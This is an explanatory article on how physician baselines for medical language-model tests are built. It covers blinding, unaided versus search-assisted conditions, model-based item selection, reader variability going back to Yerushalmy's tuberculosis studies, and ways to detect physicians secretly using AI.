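# Physician baselines for language models on medical questions: blinding, unaided answers and the limits of a single reader

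## What a physician baseline is and why medical tests of language models need one

A physician baseline is the measured performance of one or more physicians on the same questions that a language model answers, used for comparison with the model's score. The physicians who answer are called readers, a term from radiology, where they read images, and each question or case is called an item. In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test built from requests that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the best model scored 59.0 out of 100, compared with a baseline of 43.7 for physicians who wrote their own replies to the same requests.

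### What the questions look like

Medical question answering covers at least three different tasks. The oldest is the multiple-choice exam question. For example, a test-taker might read about a 60-year-old man with crushing chest pain whose electrocardiogram shows raised ST segments in leads II, III and aVF, then choose which of five arteries is most likely blocked. The best-known collection, MedQA, contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has one reference answer, called the key, so scoring only requires checking whether the chosen answer matches it.

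An open diagnostic case has no answer options. For example, the reader might have to name the diagnosis and the next test for a 35-year-old with three weeks of fever, weight loss and a heart murmur that nobody had noted before. The reader has to come up with "infective endocarditis" rather than recognise it in a list. A grader then has to decide whether "infected heart valve" counts as the same answer, and whether a correct diagnosis in second place gets any credit.

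Some tests require free-text replies. For example, a dentist might ask whether a patient should stop taking a blood thinner before a tooth extraction, or a parent might ask whether a feverish toddler can wait until morning. These questions have no single correct reply, so test makers usually ask physicians to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. OpenAI's original HealthBench (2025) works this way. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. HealthBench Professional is much smaller, with 525 cases according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and each case has its own rubric.

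Question format alone can change a score substantially. *PsychiatryBench* tests psychiatric knowledge in several formats. MedGemma, a medical model, scored 87.4 percent on multiple-choice questions and 81.7 percent on open-ended management plans, but it identified the full set of specific disorders in a case only 45.0 percent of the time. This is one model in one branch of medicine, but because format can affect scores this much, a physician's exam score cannot serve as a baseline for a model that writes management plans.

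### Four jobs for a physician

Nearly all of these studies use physicians, but often for something other than answering the questions. Physicians may do any of four jobs, and only the first directly produces a physician baseline.

The physicians' first job is to answer the test items themselves. For *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' own replies to every task. They matched the physicians to each task's specialty, set no time limit and allowed web access.

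Physicians also write the reference, which is the answer key or rubric. Different physicians must answer the questions, because anyone who wrote the key would automatically score 100 percent against it. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes the usual arrangement in radiology, where a panel of independent experts, separate from the readers, sets the reference.

A grader judges answers that he or she did not write. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 questions drawn from clinicians' real queries. They compared two answers at a time, without knowing which system had produced each. Their verdicts show which system physicians prefer, but not how well a physician would have answered.

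Finally, physicians work with the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After picking an answer to a question, the physician saw the answer chosen by an AI system, CORA, and the documents it cited, then kept or changed the original choice. The first picks are unaided in the sense that the physician had not yet seen any AI output for that question, so they can serve as a baseline. The final picks measure a physician and a model together, so reporting them as "physician accuracy" would include the model's influence in the baseline used to judge it.

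A single project can have physicians do several of these jobs. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), some physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel compared those replies with the models' replies. Physicians also wrote the rubrics for the company's other tests. This is fine as long as the groups stay separate and readers can tell which group each number came from.

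### How the jobs get mixed up

Readers often can't tell whether a model was compared with physicians, and the most common mistake is to assume that "physician-evaluated" means it was. A much-discussed *Nature Medicine* paper of June 2026 shows how readers can make this mistake. Researchers at NYU Langone Health compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI reference tools made for clinicians. Dennstädt's news report for heise, *Medicine*, describes the test's three parts: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks, and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own chatbot. Twelve physicians graded the answers to those 100 queries on a scale from 1 to 4.

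A summary that circulated online, *General-Purpose LLMs Outperform Specialised Clinical AI Tools, Nature Medicine Study Finds* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97.4 percent accuracy "in a blind evaluation involving 12 physicians and 1,800 real clinical queries". That figure is Gemini's score on MedQA, which physicians did not grade. According to the study's published *Peer Review File*, another language model extracted each final answer and checked it against the key. The 1,800 is the number of ratings in a separate physician evaluation. Six systems (the sixth was Google's AI search summary) each answered 100 queries, and three physicians rated each answer (100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800). The physicians gave Gemini's answers an average of 3.62 out of 4.

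The twelve physicians in the study graded answers but didn't answer any questions themselves, so the study has no physician baseline and can't show whether any of these systems does better or worse than a doctor. Its authors were comparing AI products, which is a reasonable aim. The file shows that the first version of the paper had no physicians judging answers, and a reviewer objected to the lack of "any blinded human (physician) evaluation". The authors met that objection by adding the twelve graders.

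When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, it reported that physicians had tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6 percent of the responses as safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. It also reported that the product beat human physicians on HealthBench Professional. Only the second claim uses a physician baseline. For the first, the announcement doesn't include the same raters' scores for physicians' own replies, which might have been 99.9 percent or 95 percent. The 99.6 percent figure is therefore less useful for comparing the model with a doctor, even though it sounds like the stronger result.

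### Why the model's score is not enough

Language models now score close to the maximum on medical exams. In the NYU comparison, Dennstädt reports, Gemini got 97.4 percent on MedQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 94.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.2. The two clinical tools got 89.6 (OpenEvidence) and 88.4. Gemini missed 13 of the 500 questions, and Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions, which a few errors in the answer key could erase. Scores this high are not new, as the review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* lists 96 percent for o1-preview, a much older OpenAI model.

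A high score on a public exam may also mean that the model has seen the questions before. Both reviewers quoted in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers may be in the models' training data. The authors conceded that they could not rule this out, and they built the set of 100 private queries partly for that reason. A physician baseline doesn't solve this problem, because if the model has memorised the answers and the physicians haven't, the comparison is unfair however carefully the physicians were tested.

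Even if the questions are new and the score is accurate, a percentage has no clinical meaning until one knows what physicians get on the same items. A score of 90 percent is poor if practising doctors get 98, and remarkable if they get 70. The score depends as much on the items as on who answers them, and test makers choose the items. Hicks and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. Cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models were about 3.5 times as common in their test as in the pool they drew from, and in about a third of the examples physicians were actively trying to make the models fail.

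Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, so 59.0 is not a failing grade, though it looks like one. The baseline also shows how the other models The Decoder lists compare with physicians, not just with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 43.8, was level with the physicians, and xAI's Grok 4.2, at 36.1, was below them.

The physicians in that baseline were writing replies to a chat request, which is not what most of them usually do at work. OpenAI also wrote the test, picked the items and makes the product that scored highest. However, it picked items that its own models found hard, which should have lowered the models' scores more than the physicians'. The 43.7 is informative, but it is the score of particular physicians under particular conditions and should not be taken as the score of doctors in general.

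### Where the method comes from

The practice of giving several physicians the same material and counting their answers comes from tuberculosis screening. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes an experiment from after the Second World War, when US health authorities wanted to know which type of chest X-ray film showed the most cases. Everyone in a Veterans' Administration institution (1,256 people, judging by the number of films) had four chest X-rays in a row, each on a different type of film. Five experts independently read all four sets. Two to three months later they reread the standard large celluloid films, for a total of 25 complete sets of readings.

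The experiment was meant to compare types of film, but the readers turned out to be the problem. On the same celluloid films, one reader called 56 people positive and another called 100. Yerushalmy then worked out what would have happened with a single expert, whom he calls reader N. N found 59 positive cases on the celluloid films and missed between 24 and 30 percent of them on the other three types, which made the cheaper films look clearly worse. But when N read the celluloid films again, 22 percent of the cases he called positive were ones he had missed the first time, so most of the cheaper films' apparent weakness came from N disagreeing with himself. Yerushalmy's remedy was to count a case as positive only if at least three of the five readers did. That left 61 cases, and by the same majority rule the readers missed 10 percent of them on each of the other film types, so the difference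 between the films disappeared.

Radiologists disliked the finding. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) describes how it led to repeat studies in Denmark, the Netherlands and elsewhere, and contributed to an early interest in computer-aided diagnosis. Lee Lusted, one of the first to propose that computers assist doctors' reasoning, had volunteered as a reader in one of the follow-up experiments of the early 1950s.

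The design that grew out of this work is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers interpret several cases so that the result can hold for other readers and patients. Regulators now rely on it for AI tools that interpret images. In a typical example, reported in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014), ten radiologists read bowel scans from the same 107 patients with and without software that marks possible polyps. Physicians in a reader study have to commit to an interpretation that can turn out wrong. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* distinguishes such studies from surveys that ask clinicians whether they "like" a tool.

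Radiology researchers usually tested whether the same physician does better with a tool than without it. A physician baseline for a language model more often compares the model answering alone with physicians answering alone. A model can outperform physicians in this comparison without helping those who use it.

### Four decisions

A baseline score means little unless the report explains how the baseline was built, and reports often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Forty-nine had a human baseline, 47 of those gave a score, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed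 from the model's.

Researchers must decide whether the readers may use only their memory, conventional resources such as textbooks, guidelines and web search, or anything except AI. The physicians who scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional had a browser and no deadline, so their score is not a closed-book baseline. The CORA experiment had no group that used guidelines or search instead of the model. A physician who improved after seeing CORA's answer and its sources might have improved just as much with a good textbook.

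A physician baseline also needs blinding, which means keeping from participants any information that could change their answers or judgements. The physicians must not see the model's answer or the answer key before they commit to their own answers. Graders should not know whether a person or a machine wrote the text they are grading.

The order of answers matters when the same physician answers both with and without the model. CORA's testers recorded the unaided answer first and showed the model's answer immediately afterwards. Mallett and colleagues instead left two months between the two readings and shuffled the order of patients and conditions, so that memory of a scan would not affect the second reading.

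Researchers also have to decide how many physicians to ask. The imaging studies covered by *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* used between 2 and 258, with a median of 6. Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers may be tempted to ask only one. With a single reader, Yerushalmy could have counted 56 or 100 tuberculosis suspects on the standard film, depending on whom he hired.

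## What "unaided" means: memory alone, books and search, or everything except AI

A physician who answers unaided has seen no AI output for the item, but may or may not have been allowed to open a textbook or search the web. On some items, that access largely determines whether the answer is right. Few doctors know by heart the right antibiotic dose for a child with failing kidneys, for example, but most could find it within minutes. On a test full of such questions, physicians would score terribly from memory and almost perfectly with references.

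### Three conditions

Under the strictest rule, physicians see only the question and answer from memory, as in a traditional licensing exam. The score measures what they know and can work out on the spot. This rule is the natural match for a model that runs without search. It still favours the model in one respect, because the model is trained on far more medical text than anyone can remember, while doctors learn early on which facts to look up instead of memorising.

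With conventional resources, physicians may also use textbooks, guidelines, medical databases and web search, but not AI, and they have a deadline. Their scores then also reflect how well they find information and judge whether it applies to the patient. This condition is the closest to how doctors worked before language models, provided the deadline is realistic. A doctor with five minutes for a case may not have time to consult a guideline.

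Physicians with conventional resources and no time limit show roughly the best that a doctor can do alone, which few patients ever get. Beating them is a hard test for a model, because haste or a forgotten fact can't explain the physicians' score. Even if a model loses to them, it might still do better than the same physicians would when they are busy.

The fair baseline depends on the question. A test of whether a model reasons better than a doctor can reasonably keep both away from reference works. A hospital that wants to know whether a model would improve on its current doctors should test those doctors with everything they normally use. The model's access to references needs a matching rule. If a model with web search outscores physicians working from memory, part of its lead may come from the search engine.

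### Time, pay, interface and specialty

Removing the time limit doesn't ensure that physicians work slowly. In a Microsoft experiment reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues let physicians spend as long as they liked on each case but also asked them to finish as many cases as possible. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case, on cases that fill several pages in the original journal, and each completed about 36, or roughly seven hours of work. "No time limit" is therefore a weak description unless the researchers also report how long people took.

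Pay affects the same choice. A flat fee per case rewards speed, an hourly rate rewards care but also slowness, and a bonus for correct answers rewards effort but also gives people a reason to cheat. Nori and colleagues' section on their physicians gives their nationality, experience and type of practice but not their pay, so it is hard to judge how much the 11.8 minutes reflects the doctors' ability rather than their financial incentives.

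The interface can also favour one side. Microsoft's physicians typed questions into a chat window and read the replies, exactly as the AI systems did. Language models work in text all the time, but doctors are less used to this format because they usually see and examine the patient, and they pick up things they would never think to type a question about.

The physician's specialty may not match the item. A cardiologist answering a question about psychosis is a weak baseline for psychiatry, however experienced. Models' scores also vary by specialty. When *InclusionMed* compared ten leading models on HealthBench Professional, the median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 49.4 in psychiatry. One of the ten, Qwen3.8 Max, scored only 23.0 in psychiatry. That is well below the physicians' overall score of 43.7, but psychiatrists may also have found those items hard, and only their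 scores on the same items could show whether the model did worse than they did.

### Microsoft's cases, answered from memory

Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them to teach doctors and picks them for their difficulty. The original articles present each case in full, but the benchmark starts the reader with only two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, failing lungs and a high red-cell count. The reader has to find out the rest.

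At each step the reader may ask about the patient's history or examination, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the reader asks for. If the reader orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In pilot studies it answered "not available" instead, but the researchers realised that readers could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. A second language model then compares the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning roughly that the patient would have received much the same treatment.

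Twenty-one physicians from the US and the UK took part, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and produced 764 diagnoses, about 14 per case. On average they got 19.9 percent right, and the best physician got 41 percent. The baseline therefore depends heavily on which physicians are chosen, and a later section covers how this affects the statistics.

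OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, got 78.6 percent. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. Its most accurate configuration, running on o3, got 85.5 percent. These figures cover all 304 cases and the physicians' cover only 56, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

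The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. One reason was that the journal's cases are online, so a physician could have found the published answer by searching for the patient's details. Another was that some search engines put an AI-generated summary above the results, which could have introduced a model's suggestion into an answer meant to be unaided. The researchers also wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability rather than the quality of whatever AI tool was available.

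Testing doctors unaided doesn't reflect how they work, as Nori and colleagues concede. In practice a doctor can search online, consult colleagues, open a textbook or read the guidelines built into many electronic record systems. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to reach the final diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues also ask whether the fair comparison for a model with such broad knowledge is one physician or a hospital team of generalists and specialists.

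The ban was reasonable for a test of reasoning, and the gap is wide enough to be good evidence that these systems beat a lone generalist working from memory on hard cases. It is much weaker evidence about doctors in general. The abstract correctly describes the system as four times as accurate as "generalist physicians", but a reader could easily mistake the 20 percent for the rate at which doctors diagnose their patients correctly. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test can't show how often the physicians or the AI systems would have diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

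### The same kind of cases with search allowed

On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a later version of the work that included physicians who could look things up. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports results of 22 percent for general physicians without references, 36 percent for physicians who used textbooks and internet search, and 83 percent for MAI-DxO.

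Accurate reports of the system's lead over physicians can differ because they use different baselines. 박 opens with the figure of up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which compares the system with physicians working from memory. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls it "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which fits the comparison with physicians who could search (83 / 36 = 2.3).

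Scores were 14 points higher with search, at 36 percent compared with 22. 박 doesn't say whether the same doctors worked under both rules, which affects how much of the difference can be attributed to search. If they did, the comparison removes differences between doctors, though the researchers would have had to keep them from seeing the same case twice. If two different groups took part, some of the 14 points may reflect who was in each group. Doctors can differ by more than that even without references. In the 2025 experiment, the best physician working without them beat the average by 21 points.

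Some of the rise could also come from physicians who found the published answer and never had to work it out. Suppose search doesn't improve anyone's reasoning, but physicians sometimes come across the original case report and copy its diagnosis. They solve 22 percent of cases anyway, so a lookup helps only with the other 78 percent. The score reaches 36 if they find the report in a share *f* of cases, where

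22 + 78*f* = 36, so *f* = 14/78, or about 18 percent.

Physicians could have produced the whole rise by looking up fewer than one case in five. The reported figures don't show that this happened, and a paywall would have stopped some attempts. But the opening lines of the Argentine case give the man's age, the country, his main symptoms and a red-cell measure to one decimal place, and anyone who pasted them into a search engine might well find the article.

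It isn't always obvious which searches are legitimate. A doctor who reads about lung infections found in Argentina is practicing good medicine, but one who opens the published report of the test case is looking up the answer instead of diagnosing the patient. Researchers can record every page that participants visit, then score the test again without the cases where someone opened the report. Blocking the journal's website is simpler, but participants can still find blogs and news articles that discuss the same patient.

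Unpublished cases would be better still, and Microsoft has some. Its benchmark also includes cases from de-identified hospital records. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the project's web page, *SDBench*, that users need credentials, training and a signed agreement to see them, so an ordinary web search shouldn't turn up the answers. 박 reports that on data from emergency admissions, MAI-DxO got 80 percent and physicians got 47 percent. The single figure for physicians can't show how much search helped them. If researchers tested physicians on these cases with and without search, any higher score with search would be hard to attribute to copied answers.

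The physicians scored much higher on the hospital records (47 percent) than on the journal's cases (20 percent), which suggests that much of the difference came from the journal's selection of difficult patients. The system scored 3.7 times as high as the physicians on the journal's cases but only 1.7 times as high on the hospital records, where it still led by 33 percentage points.

Letting physicians search answers only half of the original objection. 박 relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the participants were internists and general practitioners, while in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases like these. Access to search doesn't give a generalist a specialist's training. To compare the system with the doctors who would actually see the patient, Microsoft would have to send each case to the right specialist, or to several doctors working together,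 which would cost far more than testing 21 generalists through a chat window.

### HealthBench Professional: specialists with unlimited time

The physicians whom Hicks and colleagues recruited for HealthBench Professional had far better conditions. They answered questions in their own specialty, had no deadline, and could use the web and anything else except AI. OpenAI's June 2026 comparison of physicians and models set similar terms.

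Even so, the physicians finished 15.3 points behind ChatGPT for Clinicians. The gap can't be explained by physicians having to work outside their specialty without a textbook. The scores for the three main kinds of task, which make up about nine-tenths of the test, show where the lead came from.

| Task | Share of items | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
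| Care consultations | 49% | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 27% | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 15% | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| Whole test | 100% | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Writing and documentation, which includes drafting notes, summarising records and writing messages to patients, accounts for 27 percent of the items but more than half of the total lead. The lead on these items was 32 points, which contributes 8.6 points to the overall lead of 15.3. In care consultations, where the physician reasons about diagnosis and treatment, the lead was much smaller, at 8.3 points, and this figure is more relevant to medical judgement.

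Time and web access may not help physicians much with documentation. Doctors who are used to writing short notes will leave out some of what the rubric rewards, however much time they have. The scoring penalises length only above 2,000 characters. A low score could mean that physicians write poor notes, or that they write what their colleagues want to read.

The model's own resources also matter. ChatGPT for Clinicians runs GPT-5.4 in a workspace that, according to The Decoder, can search millions of peer-reviewed sources. In the table, GPT-5.4 alone beat the physicians by 4.4 points, and the workspace added another 10.9. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of this comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. The workspace seems to have added nothing in care consultations, which is odd if better access to medical evidence was the main benefit.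 Most of the gain came in writing, where the product's formatting instructions may have mattered more than its sources, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

The two projects' tests are too different to show whether specialists with time and a browser close most of the gap between generalists and language models. Microsoft counted correct diagnoses of rare and difficult diseases, while OpenAI awarded points for the contents of a reply, so a 15-point lead on one test can't be compared with a 15-point lead on the other. Measuring the effect of specialty matching requires giving specialists and generalists the same items under the same rules.

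### Items chosen because a model fails them

Hicks and colleagues chose their items from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that OpenAI's recent models had handled badly. This leaves room for future models to improve. It also changes the comparison with physicians, who played no part in deciding which items counted as difficult.

In a made-up example, a model and a group of physicians each get 90 percent of a large pool of questions right. Their mistakes are unrelated, so the questions the model gets wrong are no harder than average for the physicians. Someone then builds a test from the pool in which the model's failures are 3.5 times as common, making up 35 percent of the questions instead of 10 percent. The model's score drops to 65 percent while the physicians still get 90 percent, a 25-point lead that comes entirely from how the questions were selected.

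If the model and the physicians struggle with exactly the same questions, both scores drop to 65 and the comparison stays fair. Real tests only partly fit this description, because some cases are hard for everyone and others expose weaknesses specific to language models. A win by an OpenAI model on such a test is therefore more impressive than the same win on a random sample. The effect is weaker if the model being tested is newer than the models used to pick the items, since it may no longer make their mistakes.

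The results fit this account. On typical items from physicians' routine use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7. On the difficult items from routine use, their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). "Difficult" here means difficult for OpenAI's models, so the model's lead should shrink on those items even if physicians found them no harder or easier than the rest. To distinguish this effect from physicians catching up when medicine gets hard, OpenAI would need difficulty ratings that don't depend on its models, for example from a separate panel of physicians.

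The same procedure gives rival models a small advantage, because it did not select for items that Gemini or Claude fail and OpenAI's models get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 43.8, which tied the physicians, was therefore slightly easier to reach than it would have been for an OpenAI model. Microsoft's test has less of this problem, because Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases from the journal and held back the latest 56 until they had settled their methods. However, the journal's editors had chosen cases that are hard for doctors, which probably put the physicians at a disadvantage.

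### Keeping AI out of the baseline

All of these baselines depend on physicians not using AI, which has become hard to guarantee. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder, 72 percent of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48 percent a year before. Doctors who use AI at work won't necessarily break a study's rules, but a physician answering difficult cases at home, unsupervised, could easily consult a familiar chatbot.

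Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use language models, but the paper's section on the physicians describes no check that they complied. An instruction is better than nothing, particularly if it explains the reason for the rule. It works best for people who might not otherwise have realised that the rule applied to what they were doing.

Physicians are more likely to use AI by accident when search is allowed. They may type an ordinary query and read the AI summary before scrolling down. Medical reference products have also begun to include language models, so a physician told to "use your normal references" may use AI without meaning to. Researchers can prevent most of this by naming the permitted sites and supplying a browser that reaches only those, with AI summaries switched off. Physicians then lose some of the sources they know best, which may lower their scores.

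Deliberate use is harder to stop. A supervised room is the most reliable solution, but it rules out recruiting busy specialists from several countries. Remote studies can record the screen, lock the browser or have someone watch by video, but none of these methods catches a phone beside the keyboard. Keystroke records help with written replies, since a polished answer of 2,000 characters that appears all at once came from somewhere else, but they help less with a three-word diagnosis. Response time is also weak evidence, since 11.8 minutes is long enough to reason through a case or to ask a chatbot.

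Wrong answers can be better evidence of copying from a model than right ones, because good doctors and a good model will often agree on the correct diagnosis. If a physician repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong diagnosis as a popular model, copying is a much more likely explanation. Researchers can run the common models on every item beforehand and look for such matches. They can also ask participants afterwards, anonymously and with payment already guaranteed, whether they used AI. Or they can randomly assign some of the physicians to supervised sessions. If the supervised group scores about the same as the rest, widespread cheating is unlikely, although a small study could easily miss a modest amount.

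The effect of undetected use follows from a simple average. Let *u* be the physicians' true unaided score, *a* the score on answers where they used AI, and *c* the share of answers where they did. Then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*u* + *ca*.

If physicians' true unaided score is 20, their AI-assisted score is 80 and they use AI for one answer in ten, their observed baseline is 26. This makes the physicians look better than they are and the model's lead look smaller. The error therefore gives little reason to doubt a model's wide lead. A tie is more troubling, because the physicians might have drawn level by using a model.

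The same formula gives an upper limit on how much the physicians could have cheated. In Microsoft's 2025 experiment, the physicians scored 19.9 percent and o3 alone scored 78.6. If every correct answer had come from a model as good as o3, the physicians could have used it for at most about 25 percent of their answers (19.9 / 78.6), because more use would have produced a higher score. If they had used GPT-4o, which scored 49.3 percent, the limit would be about 40 percent. The physicians' low score is therefore fairly good evidence that most of them followed the instructions most of the time.

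The later figure of 36 percent is weaker evidence that the physicians worked without AI. If conventional search had no benefit, using a model as good as o3 on a quarter of the cases would have raised their score from 22 to 36 percent. AI use is therefore a third possible explanation for the rise, along with better reasoning and copied case reports, and only a record of what the physicians had on their screens could rule it out.

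On HealthBench Professional, cheating would have changed the baseline much less, because GPT-5.4 alone was only slightly better than the physicians. If physicians had secretly used it for a fifth of their replies, and those replies had scored as well as the model's own, their true baseline would be 42.6 instead of 43.7. If they had used a tool as strong as ChatGPT for Clinicians, their true baseline would be 39.9. Each breach distorts the baseline more as the models available to physicians during a study get stronger, so a check that was adequate for a 2025 study may be too weak for the next one.

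## Hiding model outputs and reference answers from the physician who answers

Keeping physicians away from chatbots achieves little if the study shows them the answer. A reader is blind to an item if, before finalizing an answer, they have seen nothing that depends on the model's answer, the answer key (for this item or an earlier one), other physicians' answers or the result the researchers expect. As a check on the first two, swapping the model's answer or the key for a different one should change nothing on the reader's screen.

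### What to hide, and how

A physician who reads a model answer suggesting a pulmonary embolism will probably start by looking for signs of one. This tendency to stay close to a suggestion is called anchoring. Good suggestions raise the baseline and bad ones lower it, so physicians and the model look more alike than they are. The usual safeguard is software that records each answer with a time stamp and locks it before loading anything else. Putting the model's answer behind a button on the same page is weaker, because the physician can press it before answering. Even a note that "the model and the experts disagree on this case" is a clue that the obvious answer may be wrong.

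Reference answers can reach the physician by accident, for example through a file named "case_14_endocarditis" or a leftover spreadsheet column. Someone outside the project should check the finished test for such clues.

Giving feedback after each item also reveals the answer key, but more slowly. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a test of research questions in which the right answer is "yes" for 55.2 percent of the questions, "no" for 33.8 percent and "maybe" for 11.0 percent. A physician who learned the right answer each time would soon notice that "maybe" is rare and would pick "no" when torn between the two. The score would rise without any better medical judgement. Learning of several misses in a row may also lead a tired physician to hurry through the rest. Physicians can get their results once everyone has finished.

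Readers still need to know the scoring conventions. In PubMedQA, "yes" means that the study found a significant difference, not that the treatment helps every patient. A careful doctor who didn't know this could reasonably answer "maybe" to almost everything. Conventions like this belong in written instructions given to both the readers and the model.

Letting physicians see each other's answers is a problem mainly for the statistics. If ten doctors have read a respected colleague's answer, their own answers are closer to one opinion than ten, but the analysis will treat them as ten. Separate logins prevent this better than a shared document, and participants should agree not to discuss the items until data collection closes.

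The expected result is the hardest thing to hide, because consent forms have to explain what a study is for and most doctors can guess from that what the researchers expect. Physicians who hear that the model beat the last group may try harder, or see no point in trying. Recruiters can still say that the study compares answers from people and software without saying which they expect to be better or how earlier participants did.

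### Physicians who already know too much

Physicians who wrote an item or reviewed it with the answer key already know its answer, but they can still answer items that other people wrote. If specialists are scarce, researchers can split them into two teams that write items for each other. But teams from the same hospital may share habits that make each other's items easier for them than for an outsider.

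Physicians who have graded model outputs for an item should not serve as readers for that item, because they have read the model's answers and probably the key. Having graded outputs for other items matters much less on a test of short diagnoses. It matters more on free-text replies, because someone who has scored hundreds of replies against rubrics has learned what earns points. The simplest solution is to collect physicians' own answers first, then have them grade replies other than their own.

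Some physicians may have seen the published answer before the study began. Microsoft's physicians worked on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which many doctors read, and a ban on searching doesn't prevent them from remembering a case. Researchers can ask whether a physician recognised a case, but only after locking the answer, since asking earlier invites the physician to try to remember it. Any recognised cases must then be excluded from both the physician's and the model's results. If a physician recognised six of 56 cases, the two should be compared on the other 50. Asking won't identify cases that a physician half remembers without realising it.

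### When the item shows the model's output

Some tasks can't be blinded. A physician judging whether a model's summary is accurate has to read the summary. Researchers can still be honest about which of their results come from such tasks, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The paper is about AI software that drafts notes of medical consultations, and language models that check those notes for missing facts. To validate the study's materials and results, one physician worked through 70 items in a single 58-minute sitting on August 14, 2026, or about 50 seconds per item.

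Fox and colleagues state how they blinded each part. They call a result a measurement if the physician could answer without seeing the machine's verdict, and an endorsement if the physician had to see it to answer. An endorsement means that a clinician checked the verdict and did not object. Three other items were open questions about method.

| Question for the physician | Items | What stayed hidden | Counts as | Result |
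|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the quoted passage support the extracted fact? | 10 | Nothing | Endorsement | Yes on 10 |
| Was the flagged defect real, and did the repair fix it? | 8 | Nothing | Endorsement | Yes on 8 |
| Were the models right to reject this test item? | 6 | Nothing | Endorsement | Yes on 6 |
| Should the study have counted this omission? | 10 | A model's category for it | Measurement | No on 8, no verdict on 2 |
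| How serious would it be to leave this fact out? | 20 | The models' grades | Measurement | Same grade on 14 |
| Is this fact in the note? | 10 | Which system said what, and whether the note had been edited | Measurement | Agreed with the new method on 10 |
| How realistic or faithful is this material? | 3 | Nothing | Endorsement | Top rating on 3 |

The physician agreed with the machine on all 24 unblinded yes-or-no items but on only 14 of the 20 severity grades. This difference can't be attributed to blinding, because choosing among three grades leaves more room for disagreement than answering yes or no. The physician also agreed with the new method on all ten items in one blinded part. Always answering "missing" would have matched the method on only seven of those items, so it can't explain that result.

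The "measurement" label in the fourth row looks generous. The ten omissions in that row were all findings that a panel of models had rejected, and the physician presumably knew this, being an author of the study who had designed its instruments. For the same reason, nobody could hide the study's claims from this physician, even where the screen hid the models' grades. Fox and colleagues disclose the conflict. An independent clinician later applied the same severity scale to 12 other findings and matched the models' grade on nine.

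A second sitting three days later gives a better idea of how seeing the model's answer affects a physician. This time the researchers removed the model's grades from the item cards and checked that nothing on screen varied with the grade. The same physician graded 24 facts in just under eight minutes, about 20 seconds each, although every item came with the full transcript of a consultation. The physician agreed with the model on nine of the 24. The researchers then showed the physician the model's grade and reasoning for the other 15. The physician changed five grades, all to match the model, which raised the agreement to 14.

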